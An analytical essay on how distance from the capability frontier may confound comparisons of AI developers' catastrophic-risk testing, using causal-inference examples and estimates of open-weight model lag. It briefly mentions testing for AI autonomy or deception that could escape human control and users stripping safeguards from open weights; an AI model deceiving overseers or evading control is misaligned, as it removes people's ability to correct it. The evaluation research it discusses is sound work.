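# Distance from the capability frontier as a confound in comparing AI developers' catastrophic-risk testing

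## What is being compared and what the frontier has to do with it

Catastrophic-risk testing means testing an AI model for abilities or behaviour that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and forms of autonomy or deception that could put a system beyond human control. The companies that build general-purpose AI models do very different amounts of it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, graded seven of these companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek reported little or none.

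Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which described the model and its tests, was 122 pages long, with 36 pages on catastrophic risks. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on its R1 model did not cover safety evaluations, and the Future of Life Institute could not find a relevant system card for xAI's Grok 3.

| Developer | Model | Biological and chemical tests reported | Cyber tests reported | Grade for risk assessment |
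|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Ten or more, high detail | High detail | C+ |
| OpenAI | o3 | Moderate detail | Moderate detail | C |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate detail | High detail | C- |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Mentioned, no results | Mentioned, no results | D |
| xAI | Grok 3 | None | None | F |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | None | None | F |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None | None | F |

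Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the closest links to the people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, and they also led in capability, so either could explain their testing. Companies with weaker models may have had less to test for. FLI chose all seven companies for the strong performance of their flagship models and did not rank them on it, but Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek all release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best such models up to about a year behind the best closed ones.

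The grades need to be read with caution because they rest on what companies disclose, and FLI admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. The two Chinese companies also work under different norms and rules. Public-facing AI services in China must pass a security assessment under government supervision, although the draft standard that companies use to prepare for it no longer mentions frontier risks. FLI also belongs to the community whose influence is in question, so its criteria lean towards the kind of work that community values. These problems are unlikely to eliminate the gap between 36 pages and none, but they do mean that the companies in the bottom rows may have run tests they did not report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) still found the divide.

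### What the testing consists of

The basic unit is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. In biology, the evaluation closest to the feared event is the uplift study. Researchers give people a task, such as planning how to acquire a biological agent, let them use the model, and compare their results with a baseline, such as what people manage with internet access alone. The difference is the uplift, the help the model adds. Anthropic was the only company in the July 2025 index to have run such a trial with human participants. Developers rely more on question sets, such as questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and compare the model's score with that of human experts.

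A typical cyber evaluation is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of text inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tested o3 on 100 of these challenges, ranging from high-school to professional level. It also ran two scenarios on a cyber range, an emulated network where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

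A low score on any of these means little if the model refused to try or the tester gave it poor tools. Testing therefore depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the model's full ability. FLI's reviewers praised Anthropic and OpenAI for testing versions of their models without safety guardrails, since those versions do not refuse the tester's requests. Even good elicitation has limits, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

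Test results matter because developers' policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces many of these thresholds. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

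Developers set out such thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and how it responds to the results. Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and restrict what users can get from the model. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, nine of them with capability thresholds. Most companies monitor two to four areas of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

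Having a framework does not guarantee testing. Meta had one in July 2025 and xAI had a draft, but both scored badly for the testing they reported.

### The frontier, and being behind it

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable models released by a given date. Because it moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do and sets no fixed cut-off for model size or the computing power used in training. A trailing developer is one whose best model is below the frontier. Its lag is the time it takes to reach a given level after the frontier does. If the leaders reach a level in January and another company reaches it in October, that company's lag is nine months. A fast follower is a company that keeps reaching new levels within months of the leaders.

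How much reason a developer has to test depends on how near its model is to a danger threshold, which can differ from how near it is to the frontier. While every model is far below a threshold, the leader has nearly as little to find as the follower. Once the frontier has crossed it, a follower with a nine-month lag has roughly nine months before its own models cross too, so it can argue only briefly that its models are too weak to be dangerous. The difference began to matter in practice in 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers announced that they could no longer rule out that new models had passed their thresholds, and added safeguards as a precaution.

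### Why people compare companies by their ties

Safety-community ties are links of founders, staff, funding or advice between a developer and the people and organisations working on catastrophic AI risk. Some companies have many such ties. One commenter on Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) writes that most of Anthropic's co-founders were deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and in the neighbouring rationalist community. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a hostile essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, treats evaluations as the safety community's flagship project and lists the people who have moved between evaluators and developers. METR's chief executive, for instance, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. The essay argues that such evaluators are not independent, and its list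 is also evidence that the ties exist and extend to catastrophic-risk testing itself.

The discussion under Matthews's essay shows how people usually argue about whether ties to the safety community changed what companies did. A sceptic suggested that any company trying to make a reliable AI product would have strong reasons to study rogue behaviour anyway, and that customers' dislike of black boxes would have pushed companies into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another commenter replied by comparing companies on citations of their recent interpretability papers and on an outside rating of their safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. The reply works only if we assume that, had market incentives been enough, companies with little connection to the safety community would have done about as much.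 It therefore uses those companies as a stand-in for an industry that the community never influenced.

Nobody can observe a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so people use Meta and DeepSeek as stand-ins, because one can look up what they tested. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines that world: language models arrive as one more cloud service, vendors sell "variance control" instead of safety, and concern about dangerous capabilities comes late. Its writer acknowledges that none of this is evidence.

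### Two complaints about the comparison

The weakly tied companies have also mostly had weaker models. Capability is therefore a possible confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates or distorts an association between them.

Suppose that members of a motoring club have their brakes checked more often than other drivers do. The club may have taught them to, or they may just drive more. People who drive long distances have more reason to join a motoring club, and they also wear out their brakes faster, so mileage could explain the whole difference even if the club had no effect on its members' habits. A fair comparison would match members with non-members who drive about as far.

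A developer whose model is well below the capability thresholds has less reason to pay for expensive tests, regardless of its founders' beliefs or its staff's connections. Some in the field accept this as reasonable. METR's *Published company policies* includes an example framework for "Pre-Frontier AI", as an illustration and not a recommendation. If lower need explains the missing tests, a comparison that doesn't adjust for capability makes safety-community ties look more influential than they are.

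Inherited knowledge could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A fast follower can learn from the leaders' publications which capabilities to test, how to test them, and what results to expect. Google DeepMind, for example, has released its cyber evaluations for anyone to use. Companies also copy one another's policies, though slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. When a follower with weak ties to the safety community does test, it may be using knowledge that community helped to produce. In the motoring example, this would be the non-member who has the brakes checked because a neighbour in the club mentioned a faulty part. Counting such testing as something industry does unprompted would make the ties look less influential than they are.

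DeepSeek's R1 shows how the complaints can apply to the same model. When R1 was released in January 2025, it matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI had already tested early versions of o1 and rated them "medium" for biological risk, because they could help experts with the operational planning of known threats. From those results, a developer could have guessed that a similarly capable model wouldn't give novices serious help, and skipped the tests for that reason. It is not known whether anyone at DeepSeek reasoned this way, but the inference would have been risky, because two models can match on general benchmarks and still differ in their biology capabilities.

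One commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that the alignment, effective altruism and rationalist communities played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, these developers' ties to those communities may have helped create their capability lead. Capability would then be partly a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect, and would need to be handled differently from a confounder.

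### Weak ties, open weights and distance from the frontier

Being behind the frontier, releasing open weights and having weak ties to the safety community affect testing differently, but discussions of the companies that test little often conflate them. This is easy to do because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Meta all fitted all three descriptions to some degree in mid-2025. Being behind reduces the need to test, and weak ties may reduce a company's inclination to do so. Open weights increase the need at any given level of capability because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot recall it. A trailing developer that releases its weights therefore has a weaker excuse for not testing than one that keeps them on its own servers.

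OpenAI is the clearest example of how a developer can release open weights without lagging in capability, having weak ties to the safety community or neglecting testing. It is a leader in capability and has long-standing ties to that community, and in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It tested them by adversarial fine-tuning, imitating what a malicious user might do with the downloaded weights, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its "High" thresholds.

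A company with weak ties and a model at the frontier would be more informative still, because a lower need for testing could not explain a lack of reported tests. xAI comes fairly close. FLI found no dangerous-capability tests for Grok 3 and did not count xAI among the companies that release their weights in full. FLI finished scoring before it could take account of Grok 4. Soon afterwards, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in saying that its most powerful model might have dangerous biological capabilities. xAI's thin record is therefore hard to attribute to a long distance from the frontier, although Grok 3, the model without reported tests, was an earlier one. xAI's ties are harder to classify. Its founder, Elon Musk, sat on the main AI-risk panel at the 2015 effective altruism conference that Matthews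 describes, and FLI's reviewers credited xAI's leadership with awareness of catastrophic risks.

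## How distance from the frontier can mislead a comparison

Companies with strong ties may test more only because they are closer to the frontier. How an analyst should handle this depends on why some companies are ahead.

Causal diagrams, which use arrows to stand for possible direct effects of one thing on another, help analysts decide which variables to adjust for. Adjusting for distance means comparing developers that are equally far from the frontier. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses these diagrams to give examples in which adjustment makes a sound comparison misleading, although researchers often get the impression that more adjustment is always better.

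### Distance as a confounder

Suppose that money, talent and country affect both a company's ties and its position relative to the frontier. A rich start-up in San Francisco can buy a lot of computing power, and it can easily hire people who worry about AI risk because many of them live nearby. A start-up in Beijing may find both harder. These are assumptions, though plausible ones, and they give the following diagram:

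ties → testing

ties ← money, talent, country → distance → testing

The top line shows the effect of interest. The bottom line shows a backdoor path, which connects ties with testing even though ties cause nothing along it. Money gets a company to the frontier, where its models are dangerous enough to need testing, and also brings the company ties.

Adjusting for distance blocks this path, because money can't create differences in testing among developers at the same distance by moving some of them closer to the frontier. The common cause is money, talent or country, and distance is an intermediate step, but Cinelli and colleagues show that holding such a step fixed also removes the bias. Adjusting for distance does not remove bias from paths that bypass it. If rich companies test more simply because they can afford to, a comparison at equal distance still attributes some of money's effect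 to ties.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) shows how much a confounder can matter in real data. Among the smokers studied, 76.2% of those who quit were alive ten years later, against 82.0% of those who kept smoking. Quitting looked harmful because older people were both more likely to quit and more likely to die. After adjusting for age and other characteristics, such as weight and exercise, estimated survival was 80.7% with quitting and 80.5% without.

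Hernán and Robins object to critics who say only that a study "may be confounded". That is true of every observational study, so it is uninformative. A useful critic names a common cause that the other side can measure and adjust for, as the objection about distance from the frontier does.

### A worked example

Imagine nine developers with testing scores out of ten. The numbers are invented.

| | Strong ties | Weak ties | Gap |
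|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 8 (three developers) | 6 (one developer) | 2 |
| Trailing | 3 (one developer) | 1 (four developers) | 2 |
| Average of all developers | 6.75 | 2.0 | 4.75 |

Someone who ignored distance would compare 6.75 with 2.0 and conclude that ties add 4.75 points to a developer's score. At equal distance, ties add only 2 points. The other 2.75 points arise because three-quarters of the strongly tied developers are near the frontier, compared with one-fifth of the weakly tied ones. Being near the frontier adds 5 points, so this difference of 55 percentage points adds 2.75 (0.55 × 5). If distance is a confounder, the lower need for testing far from the frontier has more than doubled the apparent effect of the community.

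In the example, ties add 2 points at either distance from the frontier. In reality, they might matter more for trailing companies, because customers and governments ask a frontier company about dangerous capabilities whatever its founders believe. The effect of ties would then differ with distance, and the average effect would depend on which developers were in the sample.

### Distance as a mediator

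Now suppose that the ties came first, and brought some companies the money and researchers that put them at the frontier. The diagram becomes:

ties → testing

ties → distance → testing

The scores in the table are the same in this case, but their interpretation changes. If nothing else affects both ties and testing, ties caused the whole 4.75-point gap. They caused 2 points directly, perhaps through staff who insisted on testing, and 2.75 by making the companies more capable. Comparing developers at equal distance from the frontier removes the 2.75 points, even though they are part of the effect here. Cinelli and colleagues call this mistake overcontrol bias.

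The 2 points are the direct effect, the difference ties would make between two companies with equally capable models. The total effect, 4.75 points, is the difference ties made to testing by every route. Which effect to use depends on what someone means to credit the community with. The direct effect is probably fairer for judging how seriously a company takes catastrophic risk. The extra 2.75 points are testing that became necessary once the company had built more dangerous models, so they don't clearly show that the company became more careful.

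We can't determine which diagram is right by analyzing testing scores. Hernán and Robins point out that several diagrams can fit the same data equally well, even when we know the order of events, so deciding whether to adjust requires outside knowledge. Here that means knowing from company histories who put in the first money, who the first researchers were, and whether they would have joined a company without those ties.

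Both diagrams may be partly correct. Early ties could help a company reach the frontier, and being there could then bring more ties, since safety researchers want to work with the most capable models. Hernán and Robins call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback, and they use an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV to show that ordinary adjustment fails when it is present.

In the trial, half the patients, chosen at random, get a treatment at the start. A month later, the doctors measure each patient's CD4 count, an indicator of immune health, and treat 40% of those with high counts and 80% of those with low counts. By construction, the treatment has no effect on the final health score. Yet patients treated both times score 13.3 points lower on average than patients never treated. Even among patients with the same CD4 count, the treated ones score 8 points lower.

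Weighting the scores by how common each CD4 count would be if everyone had followed the same plan gives the right answer. With treatment, half the patients would have high counts and score 76, and half would have low counts and score 44, for an average of 60. Without treatment, a quarter would score 84 and three-quarters would score 52, which also averages 60, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

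For AI developers, early and later ties correspond to the two treatments, and distance from the frontier corresponds to the CD4 count. The correct method needs enough cases to estimate how often early ties lead to the frontier, but there are perhaps one or two dozen developers worth comparing, and their histories are all different.

### Samples that stop at the frontier

Adjusting for distance can also create an association. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies of low birth weight the pattern reverses. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that reason may be more dangerous than smoking. This explanation is more plausible than smoking protecting small babies.

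Companies can reach the frontier for different reasons too. Suppose there are four developers, one for each combination of strong or weak ties and a large or small budget. If ties have no effect on testing and a large budget adds 2 points, the two strongly tied developers score 2 and 0, as do the two weakly tied ones, so there is no gap between the pairs.

Suppose also that a developer needs either strong ties or a large budget to reach the frontier. A study of frontier developers only will leave out the developer with neither. The remaining weakly tied developer has a large budget and scores 2, while the two strongly tied ones still average 1, so strong ties appear to lower the testing score by one point. This is selection bias, a distortion caused by how cases get into the sample.

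Selection by distance is a practical problem because outside raters tend to pick companies with strong models, as the Future of Life Institute did for its index. Comparing developers at equal distance has the same problem, since each group is a small sample selected by distance. If distance is a mediator and money affects both distance and testing, the 2 points in the worked example may not be the direct effect. They are likely to understate it, because weakly tied developers at the frontier will tend to be unusually rich.

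The selection of companies can also depend on something closely related to testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 risk-management criteria to score the twelve companies that had published a safety framework. Anthropic has the highest score at 34%, OpenAI has 33%, and the lowest three are Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but did not publish them. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise.

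The weakly tied companies in that sample are therefore the ones that cared enough, or felt enough pressure, to write a policy. Companies without one would presumably have scored close to zero, so the survey probably understates the differences across the industry. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of what frameworks contain, and is a problem only if someone uses the scores to estimate the effect of ties.

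### Testing that spreads between companies

So far, we have assumed that each developer's testing depends only on its own circumstances. Inherited knowledge breaks this assumption because it lets the community also influence companies with weak ties to it. Hernán and Robins call it interference when one individual's treatment affects another's outcome, and note that it is common in studies of contagious diseases and educational programmes.

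Vaccines are the classic case, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect the neighbours. The definitions in *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* use two populations, one where some people get the vaccine and one where nobody does. The direct effect is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first population. The indirect effect is the difference between unvaccinated people in the first population and people in the second. The total effect is the difference between vaccinated people in the first population and people in the second. (This "total effect" adds the benefit that spreads between people. The total effect in the discussion of mediators added the part that runs through distance.)

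The same definitions apply to the nine developers. Suppose one point of every weakly tied developer's score comes from inherited knowledge that originated in the safety community.

| | Strong ties | Weak ties | Weak ties, had there been no safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Trailing | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At either distance, the direct effect is 2 points and the indirect effect is 1, for a total of 3. Comparing developers at equal distance captures only the direct effect, because the community has already influenced the developers used to estimate scores without it. Strongly tied developers also learn from the community, but their scores need no correction because that learning is part of the community's effect.

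If distance is a confounder, the raw gap of 4.75 is too large, and the gap of 2 that remains after correcting only for distance is too small.

Development economists faced a similar problem when studying treatment for parasitic worms. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, studied a Kenyan project that gave deworming drugs to whole schools in random order. Treating some children reduces transmission to others, so a trial that randomised individual children would miss the benefit to the untreated ones. It would also understate the benefit to the treated ones, because the comparison group would be healthier than without the project. A later re-analysis found errors in the paper. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014), in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*, accepted some of the corrections but argued that the new results still supported the claim that treatment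 also benefits untreated children. Kremer and Miguel were defending their own work, but the point about trial design would hold for any treatment that reduces transmission.

A comparison at equal distance can overstate the community's influence. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* shows that the infections or deaths that vaccination averts directly are a lower bound on all those it averts, provided that the indirect effect isn't negative. With AI testing it could be negative, because a follower might read that a leader's model of similar ability passed its tests and decide not to run any. If such reassurance lowered each weakly tied developer's score by a point, the one near the frontier would have scored 7 without the community, and the total effect would be 1.

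Inherited knowledge can't account for more testing than a developer does. xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek reported no biological or cyber tests in the July 2025 index, so borrowed methods cannot have raised their results there. Correcting for inherited knowledge matters for weakly tied developers that do test.

Interference can also make it hard to say which group a company belongs to. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third in the survey of frameworks with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework, as the survey discloses. If we classify G42 by its founders and staff, it is weakly tied to the community, but part of its score comes from the community's work. If we count the help as a tie, G42 moves to the other group, although a few months of advice is very different from having founders who have worried about AI risk for years.

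Hernán and Robins would say that ties come in multiple versions, so "the effect of ties" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the version. They make a similar point about body weight. A man could gain 20 kilograms by eating more or by exercising less, and only one of these might give him a heart attack, so asking what the weight gain did to him is too vague. Asking what DeepSeek would have tested if it had had ties is vague in the same way, because the ties could be a safety-minded founder, a large investor or ten new staff members.

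Vaccine researchers can sometimes measure indirect effects by dividing people into groups that don't infect one another. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes estimators for this situation, called partial interference, including some that work without randomisation. These estimators need several separate groups, but AI developers all read the same publications and so form a single group. Researchers therefore have to estimate the size of the indirect effect from other evidence, such as signs that a particular follower adopted a particular test.

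### Too few weakly tied companies at the frontier

A comparison at equal distance needs developers of both kinds at each distance. Hernán and Robins call this condition positivity, and many researchers call it overlap. If doctors gave a heart transplant to every patient in critical condition, nobody could learn from those patients what happens without one. Overlap is easier to check than confounding, because an analyst can see whether a group is empty.

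In the worked example, only one developer near the frontier is weakly tied, and only one trailing developer is strongly tied. If the weakly tied developer had an unusually keen head of security and scored 8 instead of 6, the gap near the frontier would disappear, and one appointment would have changed the conclusion. In the real industry, xAI comes closest to being a weakly tied developer near the frontier, but its ties are hard to classify.

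If no weakly tied developers were near the frontier, an analyst could still estimate how they would score there. Strongly tied developers gain 5 points from being near the frontier, so perhaps weakly tied ones would too, rising from 1 to 6. But this estimate assumes that distance affects both kinds of company equally, which is one of the questions in dispute. A company with weak ties might test eagerly once its models became dangerous, or it might carry on as before.

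Measuring distance more finely makes the shortage worse, because splitting nine developers into five bands would leave most bands with developers of only one kind. But "near" and "trailing" are crude labels, since a developer three months behind the frontier has more reason to test than one eighteen months behind.

### Level, date and lag

When no weakly tied developer is at the frontier, an analyst can look for a match in the past by comparing a follower's latest model with an equally capable one that a leader released earlier. Such a comparison can't hold everything fixed, because of how lag is defined:

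lag = release date − date the frontier reached that level

Any two of a model's capability level, release date and lag behind the frontier determine the third. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the frontier reached level 10 in January 2024, level 20 in January 2025 and level 30 in January 2026. A follower that releases a level-20 model in January 2026 lags by twelve months. The two obvious models to compare it with are the frontier model from January 2025, which has the same level, and the frontier model from January 2026, which has the same date.

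| Leader's model | Level | Date | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released January 2025 | Same | Follower is a year later | The follower has had a year to learn from the leaders |
| Released January 2026 | Follower is lower, 20 against 30 | Same | The follower has less reason to test |

The ideal comparison would be to a level-20 model released in January 2026 with no lag, but no such model can exist because the frontier was at level 30 by then.

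Comparing developers at the same capability level removes the effect of the follower's lower need for testing, but the follower can then inherit more from the developers ahead of it. This tends to make ties look less important than they are. If developers are instead compared on the same date, the follower no longer has an extra year, but its lower need for testing affects the comparison again and tends to make ties look more important than they are. An analyst who did both might hope that the true importance of ties lies between the two results.

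That hope is reasonable, but it can't be relied on, because the extra year may also have brought cheaper tests, new laws and customers who expect a safety report, all of which could increase the follower's testing. Even when the dates match, the follower can draw on results the leaders have already published for models at its level, while nobody has published results for models at the leader's level.

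Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. If 70-year-olds in a 2020 survey save more money than 30-year-olds, the cause may be their age or their birth in 1950. Following the 30-year-olds for forty years would not show which, because social and economic conditions would also change as they aged.

A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Let D be a model's release date and E the date when the frontier reached its level, so that lag = D − E. Suppose that testing follows steady trends in all three:

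testing = a × E + b × D + c × lag

Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from b changes the prediction by k × (E − D + lag), which is always zero, so every choice of k fits the data equally well. Depending on k, lag might appear to greatly reduce testing or to have no effect, and choosing between these results requires an assumption from outside the data.

This problem applies to steady trends, but sudden changes are easier to interpret. A developer's need for testing should rise sharply as its own models approach a capability threshold, while the knowledge it inherits should jump when a leader publishes a new test or an alarming result. If a follower ignores a published biology test for a year and adopts it when its own model nears the threshold, it is more likely responding to need. If it adopts the test within weeks, while its models are still weak, it is probably copying.

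It is easier to infer from timing why a developer started testing when the developer is far behind the frontier. The leaders tend to publish alarming results around the time their own models approach a threshold, and a follower's models approach it one lag later. These two events are easy to tell apart when the lag is eighteen months, but with a lag of three months they almost coincide, and a decision to start testing could be a response to either.

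## Measurements of how far behind trailing developers are

Most published estimates of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were about a year behind. Estimates since October 2025 range from two to ten months. Most use similar arithmetic, so they differ mainly because analysts test different things in different ways.

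### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, an analyst puts all the models on one capability scale, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower, and subtracts that model's release date from the follower's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November:

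4 November − 1 September = 64 days

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because a developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. The 64-day lag at release is more useful for comparing testing. A developer decides what to test before it releases a model, so the next 29 days can't have affected that decision.

The calculation can only measure gaps that a follower has already closed. On 3 December, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

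Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead count forwards from the release of a landmark closed model until an open one matches its average score on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed ahead for 8.5 months, Claude Opus 4.5 for 4.8 and GPT-5.2 for 6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era of AI development. Three eras and a handful of models are limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly as the choice of starting model affects the result. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, but they date the latest era from Opus 4.5 because it worked more reliably in practice.

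### Putting models on one scale

Developers don't all run the same benchmarks, and an old benchmark stops distinguishing between strong models once they all score near 100%. Analysts address both problems with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered which questions correctly. Examiners can then compare students who took different exams, as long as the exams overlap enough.

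Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in work that Google DeepMind funded. It treats whole benchmarks as the exam questions:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

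Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it would predict 40% and 66%, a much larger gap between the two models. The estimates come from fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores.

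Epoch's scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) says this makes the index harder to interpret than one tied to something outside AI, such as how long a task takes a person. A lag in months mostly avoids this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores and on the release dates.

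The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a simpler formula and applies it to individual tasks:

chance of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

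Both formulas treat a model's capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but use it because it is simple. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A developer that specialises may be at the frontier in one area and well behind it in another.

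Small errors in a score can also produce large errors in a lag, because the frontier moves in jumps. In the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, which put it eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150.00. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out two weeks after GLM-5.1 and scored 150.16, slightly above GPT-5. The first closed model to score higher than Qwen was Gemini 3 Pro, so Qwen's lag is only five months. The GLM and Qwen scores differ by 0.22 points, while Epoch's margin of error for each model spans about ten points.

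Measuring lag from the first model that equals or beats the follower also slightly understates the lag when that model is better than the follower. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.45, higher than the Qwen model whose lag it determines. CAISI reduces this problem in its charts by fitting a straight line through successive frontier models, but the estimate then depends on how steady progress was.

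### Estimates for open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for models released since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. At that pace, an 8-point gap would be a lag of about eight months, so Epoch's four-month figure may be too low.

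CAISI published an estimate the same month that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. It uses 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with the five areas weighted equally. It differs from Epoch's estimate partly because Epoch followed whichever open models were best and averaged over several months, whereas CAISI measured one model from one developer.

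Cyber has the most detailed estimates of any risk domain. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those a technically minded novice could do to those for experts with over ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

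AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

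V4 Pro fits that range less well than the headline suggests. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. AISI treats cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and because a model that knows how to do the next step may still stall if it can't sustain a long plan.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) applied a cyber version of the ECI to GLM-5.3. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model matched the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If the 6-7 months are counted back from October, the lag was about two months shorter when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, because the model had made the news by mid-August.

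| Estimate | Date | Ability | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Best open models, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open models, average | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
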